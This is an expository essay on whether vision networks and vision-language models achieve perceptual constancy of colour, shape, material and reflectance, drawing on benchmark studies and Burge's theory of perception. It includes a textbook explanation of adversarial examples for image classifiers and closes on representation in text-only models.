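During training, DeepCC received no more credit for choosing a chip close to the correct one than for choosing a completely different colour. Even so, one of its layers arranged the chips much as the Munsell system does, by hue, saturation and lightness. The Munsell arrangement accounted for 91% of the variation in that layer's arrangement. It accounted for at most 53% in the other networks, which were more accurate, so constancy does not require a human-like arrangement of colours.

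A network may learn to use lighting cues that have little to do with the scene. Many rendering programs follow simulated rays of light, which leaves shadowed areas grainier than lit ones. When Flachot and colleagues trained new copies of their lightness network on images with this grain, the copies scored 0.97, almost perfect constancy. Human scores were slightly lower with grainy images than with clean ones. When the researchers removed every other cue to the lighting, the copies still scored slightly but reliably above zero. The grain is a good guide to illumination in these images, but it would be missing from a real room.

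This matters for Burge's test of whether assumptions about the world explain a network's errors. Unlike an assumption about shadows, a rule about rendering noise concerns how the picture was made, not the environment. A network that relies on such noise may track reflectance very well across its training set, yet we could predict its failures on photographs without mentioning any assumption about surfaces or light.

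Training without labels would be a better test of whether constancy can develop from images alone. Flachot and colleagues propose contrastive training, which they think might also lead to more human-like strategies. But if researchers choose pairs of images that show the same surface under different lights, they supply distal information again. A fixed camera in a room could avoid this, because it would record the same surfaces as daylight changed, without anyone identifying them.

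### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn mostly from images paired with text. A caption such as "a white plate on a red cloth" describes the scene as a person with constancy saw it, so these models also receive a kind of distal label, though a far less precise one.

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Haoran Sun and colleagues tested 155 models on photographs, videos and classic psychological displays. They describe 253 experiments but base their results on 236. The individual scores are consistent with 50 questions on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size.

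| Constancy | Questions | Mean of all models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 58.8% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Shape | 30 | 72.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Size | 156 | 58.4% | 84.0% | 92.9% |

Models scored significantly higher on shape than on colour or size, and their colour and size scores did not differ significantly. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in overall accuracy. The number of parameters accounted for the most variation between models in size constancy (31%) and the least in colour constancy (10%). OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had the best overall score, 91.1%.

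Sun and colleagues give no human scores for comparison, so 91% is hard to judge. The advantage for shape rests on only 30 questions, which may have been easier. Sun and colleagues suggest that models solve them by geometric short cuts. A model can also say that a tilted plate is round because it recognises a plate and has learned from text that plates are round, without recovering the shape from the image. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail to perceive slant from surface texture, one of the cues that people use for shape constancy. A fairer test would use unfamiliar objects, some of them elliptical, at slants that made their outlines match.

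Tests with well-known illusions have a similar weakness, because the correct answers appear in many books and web pages. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) therefore pairs classic figures with altered versions and adds control figures for both. If a model repeats the textbook answer after the figure has changed, it is recalling the answer rather than reading it off the image. A wrong answer can also mislead. *Do You See Me* (2025) tested form constancy by asking models to detect slight rotations of a square. The models scored zero even when the square was 28 pixels wide, twice the assumed width of the patches into which they divide an image. Such failures may come from limited resolution rather than a lack of constancy.

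The best evidence on models released in 2026 concerns material constancy. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and compared their answers with 21,000 collected from 420 people. In the basic task, a model sees a rendered object and must say which of two others is made of the same material. The two candidates differ from the first object in either shape or lighting, and guessing would score 50%.

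| | All trials | Lighting changed | Shape changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2% | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 77.0% | 79.9% | 74.1% |

Qwen3.8, the best model overall, slightly outperformed people when the lighting changed but did worse when the shape changed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues think the unusual shapes, such as spheres covered in ridges, may partly explain this. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model with 32 billion parameters, scored 60.9%, well below the smaller Qwen3.8. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, however, the score rose from 63.4% with 12 billion parameters to 75.7% with 31 billion.

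The researchers also conclude that models can use context, because extra objects in the image improved their accuracy on the hardest fifth of trials. This evidence is weak because the researchers picked each model's hardest trials by its own earlier scores. Some of those scores were low by chance, so accuracy on those trials would tend to rise on a second test even without the extra objects. Over all trials, accuracy fell for nine of the 12 models when the extra objects were present, and fell slightly for people too.

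Qwen3.8 and people both tend to make the error of judging the same material as glossier under some kinds of lighting than others, and largely under the same kinds. But when asked whether two objects were made of the same material, Qwen3.8 answered yes too often. Even when the materials differed and it had described them as differing in both gloss and metallic appearance, it called them the same 39.5% of the time, compared with 14% for people. A tendency to answer "same" raises a model's score when only the lighting or shape has changed, but constancy also requires detecting changes in material.

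## Texture, viewpoint and adversarial failures in vision networks

Vision networks also make errors that seem very unlike human ones. Some have labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, failed to recognise familiar objects in unusual positions, or changed their answer after an alteration too small for people to notice. Newer networks have overcome some of these failures. Those that remain can suggest that networks track features of the image rather than of the objects in it, though not all of them support that conclusion.

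### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The researchers scored only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

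People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on a large set of labelled photographs called ImageNet, scored 22.1%.

Texture alone predicts ImageNet's labels well. Networks that could use only patches 9 pixels wide put the right category among their top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

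Later studies found flaws in the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second object's texture also filled the background, and that people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as retraining on repainted images had.

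The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that when ImageNet-trained networks could choose from all their categories, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the original images and the texture in 21%. They built a new test that shows shape and texture in separate images. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference. The new figure depends partly on their choice of categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture.

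Burgert and colleagues instead disrupted one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed images to reduce fine detail, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up object parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with more recent methods kept 62%. These results suggest that the older network relied heavily on medium-sized parts, such as a wheel or an ear. They are weaker evidence that it could do without texture, because the smoothing left about half of the fine detail by the researchers' own measure, and they had mostly chosen images that a ResNet-50 already classified with high confidence.

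Many later models favour shape over texture on the original test. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports scores for image generators adapted to classify pictures.

| | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
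| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, repainted training images | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, answering questions | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |
| Imagen | 99% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |

Changing the wording of the prompt affected the shape bias of the vision-language models, and Gavrikov and colleagues could move one model's bias between 49% and 72% this way. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, still rely mostly on texture, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape.

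Newer tests have found other differences between models and people. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, combined the coarse, blurry detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object shown in coarse detail 79.5% of the time, while four recent models named it 42% to 60% of the time. The human figure depends partly on how large the picture looked on each person's screen, because fine detail is harder to see in a small or distant image.

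In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) reduced photographs to plain silhouettes. On one set of 100 categories, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 84.6% to 17.1%. Baranwal and colleagues attribute such drops to reliance on texture, but a silhouette also lacks the contours inside an object, and they shrank every image to at most 200 pixels across. On a set of thin objects, whose outlines are more distinctive, the average accuracy of 16 open-weight models fell only from 47.5% to 46.5%.

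### Unusual poses and new viewpoints

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn and colleagues used computer graphics to render familiar objects in unusual poses, and found that these easily fooled networks. The method searches for poses that reduce a network's accuracy, and the change of pose need not be small (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Such a search shows that there are poses that fool the network, but testing random poses gives a better idea of how common they are.

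For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked thousands of people to photograph household objects at home, with the room, orientation and camera angle chosen at random. The set has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. Leading networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet, although most of the objects were in the middle of the picture and in full view.

That gap has nearly closed. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 79% on ObjectNet for a network whose main training used no labels, 13 points above its predecessor. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images and captions. Versions of it scored 86–87% on the ObjectNet categories that also appear in ImageNet, and about 83% on ImageNet itself. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because ObjectNet shares only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so there are fewer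 wrong answers to choose from.

A high score on ObjectNet shows invariance to pose, but not constancy of shape, which also requires telling one chair's shape from another's. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, set a task that requires both abilities. Each trial shows two views of one object and one view of a similar object, and the observer has to find the odd one out. Some of the objects are abstract shapes with no name, so knowing what chairs usually look like does not help. The researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1:

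score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

People scored 78%, and the best network, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, which is equivalent to about 63% correct when there are three pictures to choose from. People lose their advantage when they see the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Bonnen and colleagues suggest that people need time to move their eyes between parts of an object.

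Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, closed this gap with VGGT, a network trained to estimate depth and camera position from several photographs of a scene. With no training on the task, VGGT scored 83.0%, against 78.9% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, a smaller version of DINOv2, scored 28.5%. People's accuracy also rose with VGGT's confidence, from 63.0% on its least confident trials to 92.5% on its most confident ones.

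Many vision-language models still have trouble with viewpoint. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open models, which were 84.2% accurate at telling whether an object had turned. They scored 39.2% when judging roughly how far it had turned, where guessing would score 33.3% and people scored 88.9%. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a place. Accuracy from the original viewpoint rose from 25% to 65% as model size grew from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters. After a viewpoint change of 45° or more, accuracy stayed between 12% and 26%, where guessing would score 25%.

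The strongest commercial models do better on spatial puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 visual tasks, some of which involve folding or three-dimensional views. GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.6% on these tasks and 80.6% on a version that differs more from the training examples. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. These averages cover many skills, so they don't show how well either model handles a change of viewpoint alone.

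### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network go wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a well-known case in which a network correctly classified a photograph of a panda, then classified a slightly altered copy as a gibbon with high confidence.

The alteration can be small because it pushes every pixel in a direction that favours the wrong answer. Suppose that a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and that each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 increases the score by

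10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about √10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many small changes can add up similarly in them.

This explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why the network is sensitive to those pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the sensitivity to patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs but that people cannot interpret. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. A picture that a person would see as a dog might be labelled "cat". The new network still classified ordinary photographs well, so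 the alterations must have contained patterns that predict those labels in real photographs. In another experiment, they removed such patterns from the training images, and the resulting network was harder to fool but less accurate.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

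People are not completely immune to these alterations. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people who saw images briefly made more errors when the images had been altered. As a control, the researchers flipped each alteration upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped alterations were just as strong but caused fewer errors, so the researchers concluded that the direction of the change mattered to people too, and that the alterations did not merely make pictures harder to see. When the correct category was not among the options, the alterations also pushed people's choices towards the intended category.

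*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) found closer agreement between people and networks, but it used a different task. People guessed which label a machine had given, and 87% of them did better than chance on images with a small altered patch near the edge. This is weaker evidence that people and networks see alike, because a person who plainly sees a panda can still guess that a machine labelled it a gibbon.

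### What a failure shows

A network that labels the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant" could be responding to the wrinkled surface depicted, rather than to a pattern in the image. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a property of the image, a region whose statistics are the same throughout. But wrinkles are also a property of the elephant's skin, as distal as the elephant's shape. The network may even be right about the surface, since the picture shows something cat-shaped with skin like an elephant's.

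The test also concerns categories, and someone can miscategorise an object while seeing its shape and colour correctly, as John may have done with the plastic scorpion. Similarly, a network could register the cat's outline but still label the image by the skin. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) found that vision encoders pass on information about both shape and texture, and that the language model tends to suppress one of them.

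Failures to match objects across viewpoints can mislead in the same way. *Same Space or Not* (2026) gave 17 encoders four views of a scene, one of which contradicted the others, and took each encoder's answer to be the view whose output was least similar to the rest. The encoders scored about 19–22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But overall similarity also depends on the camera's position, which human percepts preserve too. DINOv2-Large did badly when Bonnen and colleagues compared its outputs for similarity, yet VGGT, which receives its input from a fixed copy of the same encoder, matched people. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information about shape, though Burge would add that carrying information is not the same as representing.

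Failure in strange conditions does not rule out constancy either. People have lightness constancy even though charcoal-coloured paper looks white to them when it is alone in a spotlight.

To tell whether a network tracks the image or misrepresents the object, we need to know how its errors change when the scene changes. Suppose a network estimates the spacing of the ridges on tree bark, after training on photographs taken mostly from 2 m away. It might convert the spacing in the image into centimetres as if every tree were 2 m away, or it might use cues in the rest of the scene to allow for distance.

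| Real spacing | Real distance | Distance the scene suggests | Spacing in the image | Estimate from the image alone | Estimate allowing for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2 m | 2 m | 0.29° | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 cm | 4 m | 4 m | 0.14° | 0.5 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 cm | 4 m | 4 m | 0.29° | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| 2 cm | 4 m | 2 m | 0.29° | 1 cm | 1 cm |

In the last row, both networks make the same mistake, so that error alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ when only the distance cues change, as between the last two rows. The estimate stays the same if it comes from the image alone, but halves if the network allows for distance. A network that estimates the tree to be 2 m away should also estimate the trunk to be half its real width. Errors that follow the distance cues and agree across several properties are evidence that the network misrepresents the scene, while errors that depend only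 on the pattern in the image are evidence of proximal tracking.

The networks restricted to patches 9 pixels wide would fail this test because their design prevents them from relating the texture in one patch to signs of distance elsewhere. They are the clearest case of proximal tracking among these examples. The texture-bias score does not show whether ResNet-50 would pass, because the experiment did not vary a surface's distance, slant or lighting while keeping its texture the same.

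Vision-language models' trouble with rotation looks more like proximal tracking, because a model could detect that something has turned just by noticing that two images differ. But low accuracy could also come from a consistent misjudgement. A model that judged every rotation to be half its real size would often choose the wrong answer, yet its estimates would still rise steadily with the true angle. Researchers could check this by plotting estimates against true angles instead of only counting correct answers.

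Some adversarial examples exploit a blind spot in one network's weights. Such a blind spot reflects no assumption about the world, so the error is more like a malfunction than an illusion. Others exploit the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, which are closer to the cues behind human illusions because they are usually a good guide and mislead only when someone has tampered with the image. But a pattern that predicts "gibbon" might come from the animal's fur, or from the cameras and settings used to photograph it. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner raises the related question of whether such patterns are artefacts. Photographing the same animals with different cameras and lighting would help to answer it. If a pattern disappears when only the camera changes, a network that relies on it is responding to how the picture was made. If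 the pattern stays with the fur across these changes, the network may be responding to a real property of the animal that people do not notice.

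## Machine recovery of shape, reflectance and illumination

A network can label photographs without working out how much of a pixel's brightness comes from the surface and how much from the light. Other vision systems are designed mainly to separate the two. They take an image and output the scene's reflectance, shape or lighting, so researchers can check directly how well they distinguish one from another. Such checks don't settle whether this ability brings these systems closer to perceiving, in Burge's sense, than a network that learns its answers some other way.

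### Splitting an image into reflectance and shading

Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978), in *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, proposed that early vision should turn an image into a set of aligned maps, one each for reflectance, distance, surface orientation and illumination. They called the maps intrinsic images. Part of their evidence was human constancy. People can judge shape, size and colour in scenes unlike any they have seen, so a machine should not have to recognise objects first. For a matte surface lit from a single point, they gave the formula

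image intensity = illumination × reflectance × cos i

where i is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. Researchers now usually combine the illumination and the cosine into one quantity, shading, and write I = R × S.

Each pixel supplies one number, I, and the equation has two unknowns. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 0.40, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.16.

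| Interpretation | Reflectance (R) | Shading (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Light paint beside dark paint | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 |
| One paint, with a shadow or fold | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.225, 0.20 |
| Perfectly even light | 0.8, 0.72, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Darker paints, stronger light | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 |

Every row reproduces the image exactly, as would infinitely many others. Choosing between them requires a prior. Retinex assumes that reflectance changes abruptly and shading changes gradually, which rules out the second and third rows. The remaining two rows differ only in overall scale, which most methods leave undetermined.

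Like retinex, that prior fails where the light changes sharply, including where a surface changes direction. Adelson and Pentland distinguish such a change from a change of paint. Barrow and Tenenbaum suggest looking at a small part of a painted wall through a tube. Its gradual change in brightness could come from uneven light on a flat wall or from a wall that curves away. The tube hides the wall's straight edge, which would normally show that the wall is flat. Current methods use networks trained on large sets of images to learn which interpretations are likely, instead of relying on one rule about edges.

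### Stable reflectance and correct reflectance

A common test of these methods uses 5,230 photographs, each with about 100 human judgements of reflectance. People compared pairs of points and said which surface was darker, if either. The score, called WHDR, is the weighted share of judgements that a method contradicts. *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors (2025)* reports a score of 10.8% for one network after extra training. Other tests rescale the estimated reflectance to fit the true values as closely as possible, then compare the two.

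Both kinds of test score one photograph under one light, so neither measures constancy. Woo (2026), in *Albedo Drift*, measured it by giving networks photographs of the same scene under different lights:

drift = variation in estimated reflectance / variation in the photographs

A correct method has a drift of 0, and one that returns the photograph unchanged has a drift of 1. For example, a pixel might have 1.0 times the photograph's typical brightness under one light and 0.5 times under another, while the network estimates its reflectance at 0.8 and 0.7 times the typical value. The estimates differ by 0.1 and the brightnesses by 0.5, so the drift is 0.2.

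A network can score better on this measure without recovering reflectance any better. If it moves every estimate nine-tenths of the way towards the typical value, 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.98 and 0.97, and the drift falls to 0.02, but the dark surface becomes almost indistinguishable from a typical one. Woo found this effect after further training a network called C&A v2 to make its reflectance maps agree across lights.

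| | WHDR | Drift | Contrast, relative to the photograph | Error against true reflectance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, unchanged | 40.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.039 |
| C&A v2 | 21.7% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| Marigold-IID | 21.5% | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.012 |
| C&A v2, trained for agreement | 36% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.033 |

The drift and contrast figures come from 30 photographed scenes, and the errors come from computer-generated rooms. C&A v2 and Marigold-IID agree with people about equally often, but one drifts twice as much as the other. The further training made C&A v2 more stable and much less accurate. Across 19 versions of these and other methods, lower drift went with higher error (rank correlation −0.82). After Woo adjusted every map to the same contrast, the correlation became +0.79. The flattened maps are invariant but lack constancy, because they no longer give different surfaces clearly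 different values.

Most of the remaining error did not depend on the light. In the computer-generated rooms, only 3–16% of the published networks' error changed when the lighting did. A network that gives a surface the same wrong reflectance under every light could have constancy and still misrepresent the surface. But the two lightings in each room shared much of their shading, so some of the stable error may be shading that the network wrongly included in its reflectance estimate both times. For Woo's laboratory objects, which were lit from ten directions, the share of error that changed with the lighting was larger, at 6–28%.

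### Inverse graphics

Inverse graphics tries to recover the description of a scene from an image, the reverse of what a graphics program does. In one version, analysis by synthesis, the system guesses a description, draws it, compares the drawing with the image and adjusts the guess until the two match.

Suppose a pixel's value is 0.2, the illumination is 1 and the system assumes a reflectance of 0.4. If the surface faced the light, the rendered pixel would be 0.4, which is too bright. Tilting the surface by 60° halves this to 0.2, which matches the image. But a surface with a reflectance of 0.2 that faces the light matches equally well. A match shows only that an interpretation is possible, so the method still needs priors, often within a Bayesian model, to choose between interpretations.

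The repeated guessing is also slow, but a network can avoid it by learning to produce a description from an image in one pass. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) trained a network to compress a picture of a face into 200 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. They wanted one number to represent the direction of the light, two the pose of the head, and the other 197 the face itself.

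To achieve this, they trained the network on batches of 20 pictures in which only one thing changed. In a batch where only the light moved, the network replaced the other 199 numbers with their averages before rebuilding the pictures, so only the light number could account for the differences between pictures. A weaker signal pushed the other numbers towards their averages, so that the network would describe the face the same way wherever the light was. After training, changing the light number alone produced the same face under new lighting.

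This comes close to the two conditions for constancy, since the numbers for the face should stay the same when the light moves and change when the face does. However, the network had help in learning to separate face from lighting, because Kulkarni and colleagues trained it on pictures from a computer model of faces and sorted those pictures by what had changed.

Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, used a fast model of this kind to explain how brains process faces. The model infers from an image the quantities that a graphics program would need to draw the face. According to MIT News, its activity is closely correlated with electrical activity in the brain regions of non-human primates that respond mainly to faces. Calbick, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for efficient inverse graphics in the human brain*, extended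 the comparison to recordings from people.

If the match holds up, the best account of these brain regions includes the shape of a face as well as patterns of light, as Burge would expect. The correlation is stronger evidence for his view if models without scene variables fit the same recordings poorly.

### What probes find

Some networks carry information about distal properties even though nobody trained them to report any. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small program that reads a property such as depth from the network's internal activity, while keeping the network fixed.

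*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) used probes to test a range of networks for information about depth and surface orientation. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and the image generator Stable Diffusion did best. Probes of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, recovered little more than rough regularities, such as that floors are close to the camera.

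El Banani and colleagues also tested whether the networks' activity could be used to match points on an object across two views. Most networks managed small changes of viewpoint but did very badly with large ones. Stable Diffusion tended to confuse similar parts, such as the legs of a chair, apparently because its activity combined the kind of part with the part's position in the picture. The paper describes such networks as "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". A network can therefore carry good information about the depth of each visible surface without treating the object as the same from a new angle.

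Reflectance and shading can be recovered too. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, used as few as 250 labelled images to train small adapters that made several image generators produce maps of depth, surface orientation, reflectance and shading instead of pictures. An adapter alters the network slightly, so the training might have added the information these maps require. To test this, they repeated the training on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights. That copy failed to produce maps of surface orientation, which suggests that the original had acquired the information while learning to make pictures.

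The reflectance maps are harder to judge, because Du and colleagues scored them against another program's estimates rather than true values. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More (2023)* reports that maps from the generator StyleGAN were robust to changes in lighting, unlike those from the leading methods of the time. But the method worked only for pictures that StyleGAN had generated.

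### Why an intervention shows more

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but does not establish that the network uses it. Similarly, a person can read a tree's age from its rings even if the tree does not use the rings to track its age. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how generators use the information they found.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, went further with Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by removing noise in steps. Their probes could separate the main object from its background within the first few steps, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. The probes' outlines of the object scored 0.85 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.30 for probes of a network with random weights.

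They then kept the prompt and the starting noise the same, altered the internal activity until the probe placed the object elsewhere, and let the network finish the picture. The object tended to move to the new position, which it should not have done if the network made no use of this activity. The overlap between the intended and actual positions was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. A similar change to the activity that carried depth altered the depth of the finished scene.

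So the activity helps determine the picture's layout, but it isn't perception, because no scene in front of the network caused it. A picture of an imaginary room has no real depths for the network to represent correctly or incorrectly. To get evidence about perception, researchers need to intervene in a network that takes images of real scenes as input.

### Geometry from ordinary photographs

VGGT, the network that matched people in Bonnen and colleagues' test of shape across views, is a better candidate. It can estimate depth and camera positions from hundreds of images at once, usually in under a second. *VGGT (2025)* describes it as having few built-in assumptions about three-dimensional space.

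Unlike the image generators, VGGT learned from correct depths and camera positions. These are distal labels, but Bonnen and colleagues compare them to the information people get from having two eyes and sensing their own movement. They also found that the layer at which VGGT's activity first identified the odd object predicted how long people took to answer.

*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a successor on more than 15 times as many labelled scenes, many of them with moving objects. On Sintel, a benchmark with moving scenes, the new model estimated depth to within a factor of 1.25 for 93.5% of pixels, compared with 74.1% for an earlier method. Its errors fell steadily as the researchers added data and parameters.

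These networks might rely on what scenes usually look like, or they might use the geometry that relates one view to another. If a point appears at x₁ in one photograph, its match x₂ in a second photograph must lie on a particular line, which depends on the two cameras. The rule is

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

where F is a 3 × 3 matrix that summarises the cameras' relative position and their optics.

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, found that a probe could recover F from VGGT and two similar networks, although F was never a training target. In VGGT, the probe could recover F from around the middle layers, just after the network began to match points between the two views. Disabling only four of the units that matched points, all in one layer, made VGGT's camera estimates much worse, while disabling units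 in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect.

VGGT also uses learned expectations. When Bratulić and colleagues covered part of an object in one view, about half the matching units still pointed to the right place behind the cover. VGGT also used uneven lighting to tell apart identical objects arranged in a circle, where traditional methods struggled. When the lighting was symmetrical too, every method failed because nothing in the images favoured one answer.

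### Whether the rules have to be explicit

An engineer can write I = R × S into a program, or train a network whose outputs merely conform to it. On Burge's view, writing the equation in has no advantage in principle, because a visual system follows its formation principles without representing them. The system has to represent the reflectance but doesn't have to represent the equation.

The same distinction applies to VGGT. The rule x₂ᵀFx₁ = 0 holds for any pair of views, but F depends on where the two cameras are. The probe recovered F, but nothing in the experiments suggests that VGGT represents the rule, and Burge would not require it to.

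Explicit recovery makes errors easier to explain. In the four-pixel example, a system that mistakes the dark paint for a shadow will estimate the third pixel's shading as 0.225 instead of 0.45, and so its reflectance as 0.8 instead of 0.4. Both errors come from one mistaken assumption about the light. With a network that outputs only a final answer, researchers have to find such assumptions by changing the scene or the network's activity. But Woo's results show that a system can have an output labelled "reflectance" without having separated reflectance from light.

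Burge also requires a percept to attribute a property to a particular thing. A reflectance map gives each pixel a value but does not mark which pixels belong to the same plate, so it does not meet this requirement. VGGT comes a little closer, because it must match a point in one photograph to the same point in another, even when the point's position and surroundings in the image have changed. But matching points on a surface does not pick out the plate they belong to.

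## Representation in systems that do not perceive

A language model trained only on text receives sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It can write well about colours, cities and prime numbers, but it has never seen a colour or a city. If representation begins with perception, such a model would seem to represent nothing, though whether this follows depends on what "begins" means.

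### What Burge is committed to

Burge's view that perception comes first could be any of these claims:

- Perception was the first kind of representation to evolve.
- Representing the physical world depends on perception, though not always the thinker's own.
- Nothing can represent anything unless it can perceive, or once could.

Burge holds that representation first evolved with perception, but this doesn't rule out representation in text-only models. An ability that came first historically isn't always a prerequisite for later ones. Speech came long before writing, for example, but someone deaf from birth can learn to write without learning to speak.

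He also holds a version of the claim about the physical world, since his anti-individualism makes representations of the environment depend partly on causal relations with it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, these relations can be indirect. Someone can acquire the concept of water by encountering it, learning about it from other people, or theorising about it. But such concepts still depend on basic perceptual categories, in ways the encyclopedia says nobody fully understands.

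In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that beliefs in logic and mathematics are the beliefs they are mainly because they successfully represent their subject matter, not because of causal contact. He has also argued since 1977 that anyone with purely descriptive beliefs, such as one about "the shortest spy", must have some beliefs that refer more directly, as "that red sphere" does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows for direct reference outside perception too. If direct reference always required perception, his argument would imply that a system without senses could have no beliefs.

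None of this commits him to the claim that every representing system must perceive. It doesn't show that he rejects the claim either, because the interview concerns human beliefs, and human mathematicians have senses. His account of mathematical belief assumes successful representation, so we can't use it to determine whether a new kind of system represents numbers.

### What the proofs show

The question about mathematics now applies to real cases. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised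 Riemann hypothesis. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

These systems may have learned from images as well as text, so they are not clear examples of text-only models. But it is unlikely that seeing things is what connects a system to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

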